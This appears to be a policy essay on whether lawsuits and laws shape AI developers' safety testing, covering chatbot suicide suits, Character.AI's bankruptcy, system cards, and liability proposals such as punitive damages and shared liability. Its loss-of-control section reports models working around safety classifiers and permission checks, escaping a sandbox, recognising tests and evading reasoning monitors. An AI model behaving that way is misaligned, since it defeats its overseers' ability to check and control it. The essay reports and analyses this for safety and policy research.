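| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

The self-harm scores fell after GPT-5.2 even as more families sued, though OpenAI considers the last two models largely comparable. At a score of 91.3% per reply, a conversation with 20 replies would have only a 16% chance (0.913²⁰) of containing no failures if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make that chance higher. OpenAI also designed these simulated users to be difficult.

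In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported better results than the previous model's on all three simulated tests. It also included six tests for users under 18, including tests for self-harm and emotional reliance. The simulated tests are also in two system cards from October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both also list a benchmark from OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. The benchmark covers everyday problems such as difficult relationships as well as emergencies, which is much more than a company would need to defend itself against a death claim.

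These documents show no sign that the mental health tests displaced tests for other severe harms. The October 2025 addendum kept all 11 of the older categories and added two. The one obvious omission by May 2026 is a legal test, the personal data category, which is missing from the GPT-5.5 Instant card. OpenAI probably left it out because GPT-5.1 had already scored 100% on it, and may have kept running the test without publishing the result.

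### Other reasons for the change

The Raine suit was only one of several pressures on OpenAI in 2025.

| Date | Outside pressure | OpenAI's response or testing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | |
| April 2025 | Users complain that GPT-4o flatters them | Withdraws the latest GPT-4o update |
| 21 May 2025 | Judge Conway lets the Garcia case proceed | |
| June 2025 | The *New York Times* reports on users with delusions | |
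| 7 August 2025 | | Says that tests for dependency and distress are in development |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | Lists planned improvements |
| September 2025 | Two state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission raise concerns | |
| 3 October 2025 | | Updates ChatGPT's default model |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | |
| 27 October 2025 | | Publishes the two new tests |

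OpenAI had described this work on 7 August, before the Raine suit was filed, so the suit did not start it. The subjects of the new tests also suggest a different origin. OpenAI already had two tests for self-harm, and the new ones covered delusions, mania and emotional attachment, which fit the press reports and the company's trouble with GPT-4o better than they fit Adam Raine's death. Fear of liability may still have been a motive, because Garcia had sued ten months before the Raine suit and OpenAI's lawyers presumably noticed when her case was allowed to proceed.

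Regulators may have mattered at least as much as the lawsuits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI in September about deaths linked to chatbots, when the company needed their cooperation to restructure. They cleared the restructuring on 28 October, the day after OpenAI published the new tests. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children.

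California's law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users, and it lets people sue over violations. It took effect in January 2026, but the legislature had passed it before OpenAI's October update. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025.

The lawsuits contributed to these pressures. Megan Garcia campaigned for the California law, and the Raine complaint gave reporters and officials a detailed account of what a chatbot had allegedly said to a child. A lawsuit can therefore change how a company tests its models, through publicity and politics, before anyone pays damages.

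The timing is fairly good evidence that lawsuits made OpenAI move faster and publish more. OpenAI released its updated model 38 days after the Raines sued, although its work with 170 experts had probably begun earlier. Its later tests, which simulate long conversations about self-harm, also closely match the claims in the lawsuits. But the company might eventually have added all these tests without any lawsuit.

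In August 2026 the nonprofit research group Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants from several companies. It found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. If models from developers that families had sued improved more than others after each lawsuit, that would be much better evidence that liability changed developers' behaviour, although developers that nobody had sued might also react to the lawsuits.

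### Character.AI runs out of money

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said high costs and potential legal liabilities had contributed to its cash shortage. The lawsuits therefore seem to have been one of several causes.

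Character.AI had more than $50 million of debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney would get a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to the company's intellectual property for that price, according to CBS News.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what families with unsettled claims could recover. If the company had only $20 million to share equally among creditors owed $50 million, they would get 40 cents on the dollar. Another $50 million in court awards over deaths and injuries would reduce that to 20 cents, so a family with a $10 million award would get $2 million. A higher sale price would raise these amounts. In practice, lenders with security over the company's assets and the lawyers who run the bankruptcy come first, and people with injury claims usually share what is left with other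 ordinary creditors. Insurance might add something. Families who settled in January could be in the same position if the company had not yet paid them, but the settlement terms are secret.

Character.AI is thus a real example of the judgment-proof problem arising from harm far smaller than a catastrophe. A few large awards could exceed everything the company had. If it became insolvent, another lawsuit would mostly take money from other creditors and give its managers little further reason to test.

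But Character.AI did respond while it still had something to lose. It announced new protections on the day Garcia sued, and in November 2025, when regulators were also pressing it, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That restriction probably protected children more than any test could have. In the simplest version of Shavell's model, a company with low enough assets takes no care at all. Yet Character.AI took this drastic precaution less than a year before it went bankrupt, perhaps because its managers and investors still hoped to save the business.

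Some legal pressure remains despite the bankruptcy. The filing automatically pauses lawsuits against the company, but generally not those against other defendants such as Google, which can afford to pay. Any buyer of the business will be responsible for its own conduct, so it has a reason to test even if it doesn't inherit the old claims. State officials can still enforce safety laws against a bankrupt company, though they can't simply collect damages ahead of its other creditors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general told the court two days after the filing that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy.

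### The need for a first victim

The death lawsuits show that legal exposure can push companies to test for severe harm, but under conditions that a first catastrophe would not meet. Garcia and the Raines could each identify a victim and had records of what the chatbot had written. Dozens of similar claims followed, each giving companies more reason to expect that they would have to pay. Testers also had past failures to work from, and OpenAI built its tests around difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly.

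No one can sue over an engineered pandemic that has not happened, and there are no records of one from which to build a test. If one did happen, a lawsuit could lead other developers to test more, but only after people had died.

Smaller incidents can give courts grounds to act before a disaster. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general cite an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, and that Iowa's suit has a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That count is much closer to loss of control than anything in the Garcia or Raine cases, but it too came after an incident.

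## AI developers' tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run dangerous-capability tests on their leading models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted their own products because of the results. No court appears to have held an AI developer liable for a biological attack, a major cyberattack or a system that escaped human control, so if legal exposure alone decided what companies test for, they would do little testing for these dangers. These tests and restrictions are the strongest evidence against the idea that legal risks crowd out tests for severe harm, at least at the largest developers.

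### From a threat model to a decision

A dangerous-capability test starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause a catastrophe, how they would do it, and which steps an AI model could make easier. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, looked for ways in which its Gemini 3 Pro model could help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It drew on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and the judgement of its own staff. In its simplest form, the quantity of interest is

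additional expected harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success.

Suppose ten groups a year try to make a certain weapon. Each has a 0.01% chance of success without the model and 0.03% with it, and a success would kill 100,000 people. The model then adds 200 expected deaths a year. If the chance with the model is instead 0.3%, it adds 2,900. Google warns that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because there is little historical data, but it finds them useful for deciding which scenarios to prioritize.

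The developer then sets a capability threshold at which the model would need stronger safeguards. Testers try to find out whether the model has reached it. They often use a version without safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which protections.

### Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards.

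Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, released in September, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It therefore released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as an earlier version.

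Version 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos often cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

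Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. That seems right, since CB-2 concerns replacing experts and the model's weakness was in expert judgement. But the figures on time saved come only from graders' estimates and participants' opinions. A comparison group that attempted the same tasks without the model would give much firmer evidence.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have triggered the threshold. This is an important weakness because a company that does not fix a number in advance can usually find a reason why the latest result falls short of the threshold, and commercial pressure gives it a motive to do so.

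Another of Anthropic's tests shows how much discretion a company keeps even when it sets numerical thresholds. A version of Mythos 5.1 trained without refusals ran simulated influence campaigns, and its score fell within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic knew before it ran the test that the targets were simulated.

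### OpenAI's Critical rating for cyberattacks

OpenAI calls its highest cyber threshold Critical. The company says a model at this level can find new weaknesses in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach this threshold.

Under OpenAI's rules, the rating required safeguards for employees' use of the model as well as customers'. Within the company, OpenAI encrypted copies of Astra, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and paused projects that did not yet comply. Before the release, it announced that only a group of testers would initially get the most advanced cyber capabilities. It also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour when customers used the model with tools, which it said took significant computing power.

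The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, later tested Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. It reported on 1 December 2026 that both models had broken into the network unaided in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

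The conditions favoured the attackers because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than the institute had intended. The result therefore shows what the models can do, as a dangerous-capability test is meant to, but not what a criminal could do with the product OpenAI sells. The institute said it supported the Critical rating.

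### Counting pages

The contents pages of system cards allow a rough comparison of the space given to catastrophic and legal risks. The table below groups sections by the subject of their headings and counts pages from the start of each section to the start of the next. It leaves out sections on training data, general capabilities and the model's welfare. Tests of whether a model can automate AI research count under loss of control, because an AI system that improves its successors could weaken human control over their development.

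| Subject of the heading | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 | From page 71 |
| Cyberattacks | 14 | From page 71 |
| Loss of control | 60 | 51 |
| Catastrophic risk in general | 3 | From page 71 |
| Harm to individuals (children, mental health, medical advice) | 6 | 4 |
| Bias, elections and factual accuracy | 8 | 1 |
| Mixed (harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions) | 18 | 8 |
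| Copyright, defamation and privacy | 0 | 0 |
| **Pages counted** | **125** | **64** |

Catastrophic risks take up 93 of the 125 pages in Anthropic's card, or 74%. For OpenAI the share is 80%, counting only pages 7 to 70, and would be higher if the count included the chapter on dangerous capabilities that starts on page 71. By November, OpenAI had moved these subjects close to the front in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) places the biological tests on pages 7 to 22, the same 16-page length as in Anthropic's card.

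Many of the alignment tests counted here as tests for catastrophic harm concern ordinary misbehaviour, such as misleading a user about a finished task. Even without the loss-of-control pages, Anthropic's card has 30 pages on weapons and cyberattacks, five times as many as on children and mental health.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a heading for copyright, defamation or privacy, but both touch on these subjects when describing their training data. Anthropic says its web crawler follows website owners' instructions and does not enter password-protected pages, and OpenAI says it filters its data to reduce personal information. This fits the *Bartz* settlement, in which the most expensive copyright problem was where the data came from. A legal test could also appear as one row in a table under a general heading, as OpenAI's personal data test did in 2025.

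The count is poor evidence that these companies run few copyright tests, since developers have a legal reason to leave those tests out of a card. It is better evidence that the companies test a good deal for catastrophic risks, because the cards describe specific experiments and their results. The count is also some evidence against the idea that legal exposure decides what a developer works on, since Anthropic's card has 27 pages on model welfare and no court has ever ordered a company to pay anything over that subject.

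Page counts, like prompt counts, do not measure spending. Turner describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses only 21 results, about a fiftieth of the number of prompts in AILuminate's defamation category, but they come from unpublished experiments by seven academics, so the model cannot have learned the answers from the internet.

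Legal concerns could reduce testing for catastrophic risks even at a developer that spends generously on it. Anthropic has faced the largest known copyright bill of any developer and still tests extensively for catastrophic risks, but it might have tested even more without the lawsuits. The cards do show that legal risks have not entirely displaced catastrophic ones in these two developers' testing.

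### Tests that a model can recognise

Anthropic's card gives loss of control more pages than weapons and cyberattacks combined, but the tests for it are less conclusive. A biological test measures what a model can do, while a test for loss of control must also measure what the model *would* do given the opportunity, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

Some developer tests measure whether a model could evade its overseers if it tried. In SHADE-Arena, for instance, testers give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and see whether it can do both without a monitor noticing. Other tests check for misbehaviour that nobody asked for, such as ignoring a security warning or lying about unfinished work. *Bench-2-CoP* found no questions about evading human oversight in the six popular benchmarks it examined, so the system cards cover a risk that those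 benchmarks miss.

Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. While monitoring employees' use of the model, Anthropic also found it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

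Behaviour this rare is easy to miss before release. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of catching it. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own programmers' work, which would raise that chance above 99%. In that simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A larger sample does not help if the model behaves well only during tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that similar scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because such scores should become more misleading as models improve. That may be too pessimistic about any particular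 score, but the trend is worrying. OpenAI revised the Astra card in September to state that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Anthropic has become less confident too. In the September card, it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on misalignment, including sections on the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than the company believes and that they have stronger covert abilities. The amount of work is impressive, but much of it is an argument that the company's tests can be trusted, and weapons tests need far less argument of that kind.

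### Outside testers and their limits

Companies that grade their own models have a conflict of interest, so outside tests are valuable even when they repeat the developer's work. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself, but it also brought in outside testers, including METR, and gave some of them versions of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The outside testers' findings contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model.

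Outside testers sometimes find problems that the developer has not reported finding itself. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside its permitted area. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and published it. OpenAI's Astra card also includes sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

Developers usually control the conditions of outside assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most of these assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers that share more tend to do so under private contracts, and can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Assessors who depend on a developer for access also have a reason to avoid offending it.

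Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. They recommend that level for frontier AI in general, and recommend that the leading companies soon move to the second, which involves access to more confidential information and a review of the whole company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they have some interest in a larger role for auditors. Their complaint about access is still persuasive, because it describes contracts their own employers have had to work under.

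Google has drawn similar criticism. It publishes its catastrophic-risk results in separate safety reports and Google DeepMind summarises them in its model cards, so a page count like the one above would mostly measure how the company divides its documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out its rules for severe risks. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says the April update is an improvement but its new governance section is thin. It also finds that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

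### Developers that publish little

The leading American companies are not typical. DeepSeek, a Chinese maker of open-weight models, released its R1 model in January 2025 with a technical report on the model's training and its performance on reasoning tasks. By the coding rule used above, that report scores zero in every row. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation when the journal *Nature* published a version of the report that September, eight months after anyone could download the model. SemiAnalysis reviewed Chinese models and found the same pattern at other companies.

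The DeepSeek report contains neither copyright tests nor weapons tests, so copyright tests cannot have taken the place of weapons tests. Unless DeepSeek tested in private, it neglected weapons testing.

The missing tests matter more for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot withdraw it after a bad result and users can remove its refusals. Anyone can test the model without asking permission, so outside researchers can partly make up for what the developer leaves out. But they cannot do this before the release, when a bad result would be most useful.

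### Why developers run the tests anyway

The order of events suggests that developers did not begin these tests because a law required them. Anthropic published its first policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google in May 2024, all before the European and Californian rules on frontier models came into force. But governments were already asking for such commitments. Leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test for biological and cyber risks, and Google published its policy four days before an international summit in Seoul at which companies promised to adopt such policies. Developers' motives for testing voluntarily therefore range from sincere worry to a wish to avoid stricter rules.

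Sincere worry is the hardest of these to observe, and the best evidence is a decision that puts the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic accepted in September that Fable 5.1's filters would block some harmless requests, which irritates paying customers. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

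The delay is evidence that concerns other than lawsuits can affect a developer's schedule. Its practical effect may be small, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Belief in the risk may not have been the only reason for the delay, because Anthropic sold shares to the public that same month and had a reputation for safety to protect.

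An earlier decision by Anthropic suggests the opposite. Its original policy committed it to pause if a model's dangers exceeded its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It kept its commitment to test its models regularly against catastrophic thresholds and publish the findings, which costs much less than pausing.

Developers can also revise their thresholds, as Anthropic had done by August 2026 for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision can be justified, for example if the old threshold was too vague to apply. But in November Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger one of its autonomy thresholds. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company about 1.9-fold, and perhaps as much as threefold. A company that writes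 the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results can keep testing faithfully while the tests have less and less effect on its decisions.

Reputation gives companies a reason to publish test results as well as to run tests. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement "rather than dodging". But such a rating also suggests to customers and investors that the model is very powerful, so a company may gain from announcing one. This motive gives companies more reason to run tests that produce impressive scores in biology or hacking than to look for evidence that a model deceives its makers, because customers don't want to buy a deceptive model.

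Recruitment probably matters too, though there is little public evidence of how much. Many researchers at these companies take catastrophic risks seriously, and some would presumably leave an employer that stopped testing for them. Their influence depends on how much the company needs them. If AI systems take over more of the research, as METR's estimate suggests they have begun to, the threat to resign will have less effect when tests for loss of control matter most.

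Competition weakens nearly all of these motives. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that more testing could delay a release and hurt its competitive position, and a rival that skips the tests avoids that delay. Competition weakens government demands less when they apply to every developer. Anthropic already uses outside evaluators as part of a compliance framework that covers California's law and the EU's code of practice, so some of the testing it began voluntarily would now be hard to abandon.

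## Testing laws and liability proposals aimed at catastrophic risk

A government can push companies to take catastrophic risk more seriously by ordering them to assess it and fining those that don't, or by changing liability law so that they expect to pay for more of the harm. The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI began only after someone had died, but a regulator can fine a company for skipping a required weapons test before anyone is hurt, and without proving that the omission caused harm.

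### Four laws on catastrophic risk

The EU's AI Act goes furthest, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the serious risks they find. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, but developers can skip them if their model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed, or if they can't find anyone qualified.

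Three American states rely more on publication. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

| Law | Risks to assess | What the developer must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Test its models and reduce the risks | European Commission, which can test models itself; usually outside evaluators |
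| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, as the law defines them | Publish a safety plan, follow it and summarise its risk assessments | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general and an office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar | Publish a safety plan and submit to audits | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |

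California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a part of the definition that covers models that, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Adam Raine's death would fall outside the definition, and so would a hundred similar deaths, because each would be a separate incident.

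SB 53 does not require any specific test. A developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and then do what it described. A company that runs only eleven of the twelve tests it promised therefore breaks the law, while one that promises three and runs them all does not, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to promise fewer tests. An auditor in Illinois could catch a skipped test but might find little to criticize at a company that promised only three and ran them.

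Publication requirements still have some value. DeepSeek published no safety results when it released R1, and a large developer that did the same in California today would risk a fine. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which says the recent state laws require developers to describe and publish their safety practices, argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

### Copyright in the EU code

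The EU code also has a copyright chapter. Developers that sign it promise to respect website owners' requests not to copy their pages, and to use technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. A developer can hardly know whether these safeguards work without testing for memorisation, although the chapter does not prescribe such a test.

The EU AI Act requires nearly every developer of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy, but only developers of the most capable models have to test for catastrophic risks. This is reasonable, since a small model that can memorise a song may still be too weak to help a terrorist. But it leaves many European start-ups with no legal duty to address weapons risks, even though they must have a copyright policy. The maximum fine is the same for both duties, so the penalties give developers no reason to put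 catastrophic risk first.

In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI said it would sign the code's safety and security chapter but called the copyright provisions "over-reach". Meta refused to sign any of the code.

### The price of a missing test

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's copyright settlement was 1,500 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. The company had $16.3 billion of revenue in half a year, or about $1 million every 16 minutes.

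The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a full year of revenue at Anthropic's rate, 3% would be about $980 million, or two-thirds of the settlement. The Commission has been able to impose such fines only since August 2026, and it may well fine companies much less than the maximum.

Suppose a developer can save $5 million by skipping a weapons test that the law requires. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught, but a $980 million fine would if the chance of paying it were above about 0.5%. A developer could be fined for each of several violations, but California would need to find at least six violations, and New York at least three, before the fines exceeded the saving.

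Other consequences may be worse for the company than the fine. The European Commission can restrict sales of a model, which could cost a developer far more than $1 million. An official finding that a company broke a safety law would also hurt its reputation with customers and might help a later plaintiff argue that it was negligent.

Testing laws have one large advantage over liability for harm. A leading developer can afford a fine of $1 million or even $980 million, so the limit on its assets does not weaken the threat. But regulators have to know which tests are worth requiring, and the companies that make the newest models know the most about them.

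### Punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen

Liability could in principle let companies choose their own tests if they expected to pay for the risks they took. They don't expect to pay for a catastrophe, because it would bankrupt them. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making a company pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals that it was also running a much larger risk.

Suppose that a developer releases an AI agent with a one-in-a-million chance of causing an $8 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $8 million. The same release has a 1% chance of a smaller accident, in which the agent escapes its restrictions and wipes a hospital's records, and the hospital sues. The court would add punitive damages, which are damages beyond the plaintiff's own loss, according to the formula

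punitive damages = expected harm from the catastrophe ÷ chance of the smaller accident.

That gives $8 million ÷ 0.01, or $800 million. Before the release, the developer faces a 1% chance of paying $800 million, so it expects to pay $8 million and bears the full catastrophic risk. Most such developers would never have an accident and would pay nothing, while the few that did would pay for the risks all of them took.

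The court has to calculate the damages separately for each defendant. If damages were fixed at $800 million per accident, a developer could halve its expected payment by keeping its agents away from hospitals, even if the chance of a catastrophe stayed the same. Under the formula, that precaution would double the damages for any accident that did happen, leaving the expected payment unchanged. A test that halved the catastrophic risk would halve the damages to $400 million and save the developer $4 million in expectation. This is the incentive Weil wants, but a court would have to estimate two tiny probabilities as they stood before the accident. If its estimate of the catastrophic risk is ten times too high or too low, the damages become $8 billion or $80 million.

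The method also requires smaller accidents, which serve as warnings, to be fairly common. If the chance of a smaller accident were one in 100,000, the damages would have to be $800 billion, which no AI developer could pay. Loss of control might well be preceded by many small warnings, such as agents leaving their sandboxes, but there might be none that lead to a lawsuit before a model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon.

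American law on punitive damages is a serious obstacle. Courts normally award them only for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights, and a developer can create a large risk while being as careful as its competitors. A legislature could change that rule but not the constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the hospital lost $5 million, a punitive award of nine times that amount would be $45 million, and the developer would bear less than 6% of the catastrophic risk.

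Weil's supporters can cite a 1993 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the plaintiff's loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But in 2007 the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's formula charges the developer for a risk to millions of such people, although the harm has not happened, so a trial judge would probably be reluctant to award $800 million on that basis.

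### Compulsory insurance and its limits

A start-up with $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether the damages are $8 million or $800 million. At a 1% chance of an accident each year, its expected annual loss is $50,000 either way. If the law required it to insure itself for the full $800 million, an insurer would charge at least $8 million a year. The start-up would then have to reduce the risk enough to get a lower premium, or not release the agent. Compulsory insurance can therefore stop a company from risking damages it could never pay, which ordinary liability cannot do.

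Weil has paired the punitive damages he proposes with compulsory insurance for this reason. The combination would need another change in the law, since California and New York do not let insurers pay their clients' punitive damages.

Under Shavell's condition, which still applies, insurers have to be able to see how careful their clients are. If they charge a careful developer and a reckless one the same premium, insurance removes the little incentive to be careful that the developers had from putting their own assets at risk.

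Deciding how much coverage to require is a harder problem. If Congress required $1 trillion, it would in effect ban frontier models, because no insurer could sell the policy. Developers could comply with a $1 billion requirement, but insurers would have little reason to ask for anything beyond routine tests, because their losses would be capped at that amount.

The American nuclear industry has a way to cover accidents that exceed private insurance. Plant owners buy about $500 million of cover for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every reactor in the country has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion.

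### Rivals who pay the rest

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes "shared residual liability" for AI, under which the other frontier developers would together pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not. Friedman bases the idea on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover claims against a failed competitor.

In a hypothetical case, five developers have $100 billion each, and one of them has a 0.1% chance of causing $300 billion of harm, for which it would certainly be liable. That developer can run a test that halves the risk.

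| Invented example | Value of the test under present law | Value with shared liability |
|---|---|---|
| To the risky developer | $50 million | $50 million |
| To each of the other four | Nothing | $25 million |
| To all five | $50 million | $150 million |
| Expected harm that the test prevents | $150 million | $150 million |

With shared liability, the industry as a whole has as much to gain from the test as the public does. But the developer that would run it gains no more than before, because it still can't lose more than $100 billion. The extra pressure has to come from its rivals, which can't order it to test anything but could offer to pay for the test or lobby for a law that requires it. Friedman suggests they might form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, or agree to develop and share safety tools. The insurer could make tests a condition of membership.

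Each rival would rather let another do the testing, though, since all four benefit from a test that one pays for. Rivals with access to a competitor's unreleased models would also want to slow that competitor down, and competition authorities might object to agreements that did so. Friedman believes that companies would find ways to cooperate once they had money at stake. That seems possible with only a handful of frontier developers, but it is untested.

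How the bill is divided strongly affects developers' incentive to test. Friedman would give riskier companies a larger share and suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but they reflect a company's size rather than its caution, so a developer that doubled its weapons-related testing would owe the same amount. The formula could include test results, just as bank regulators include measures of risk when setting deposit insurance premiums, but developers would then have a reason to choose tests that make them look safe.

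Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Even by pooling their assets, the five developers in the example could pay only about 3% of that. Friedman presents shared liability as one part of a larger system.

### Should a careful company pay?

Shared liability and compulsory insurance determine who pays once a court has found a developer liable, but not when a court should find a developer liable. Weil wants strict liability, under which a developer is liable even if it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends a negligence standard, with qualifications.

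One of his arguments is that strict liability might lead a developer to withhold a model that does more good than harm, because some of the benefits go to people other than the developer and its customers. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help a hospital protect itself and can also help a criminal break in. The developer would pay for the break-ins but could not collect the value of all the prevented ones. A court that applies negligence can weigh the model's benefits against its harms.

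Weil objects that negligence covers too little, because it depends on the developer having left out a reasonable precaution, and there may be no known precaution against behaviour that nobody can predict. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be negligent, just as a drug company can be at fault for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took care. In its reply to the Raines, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

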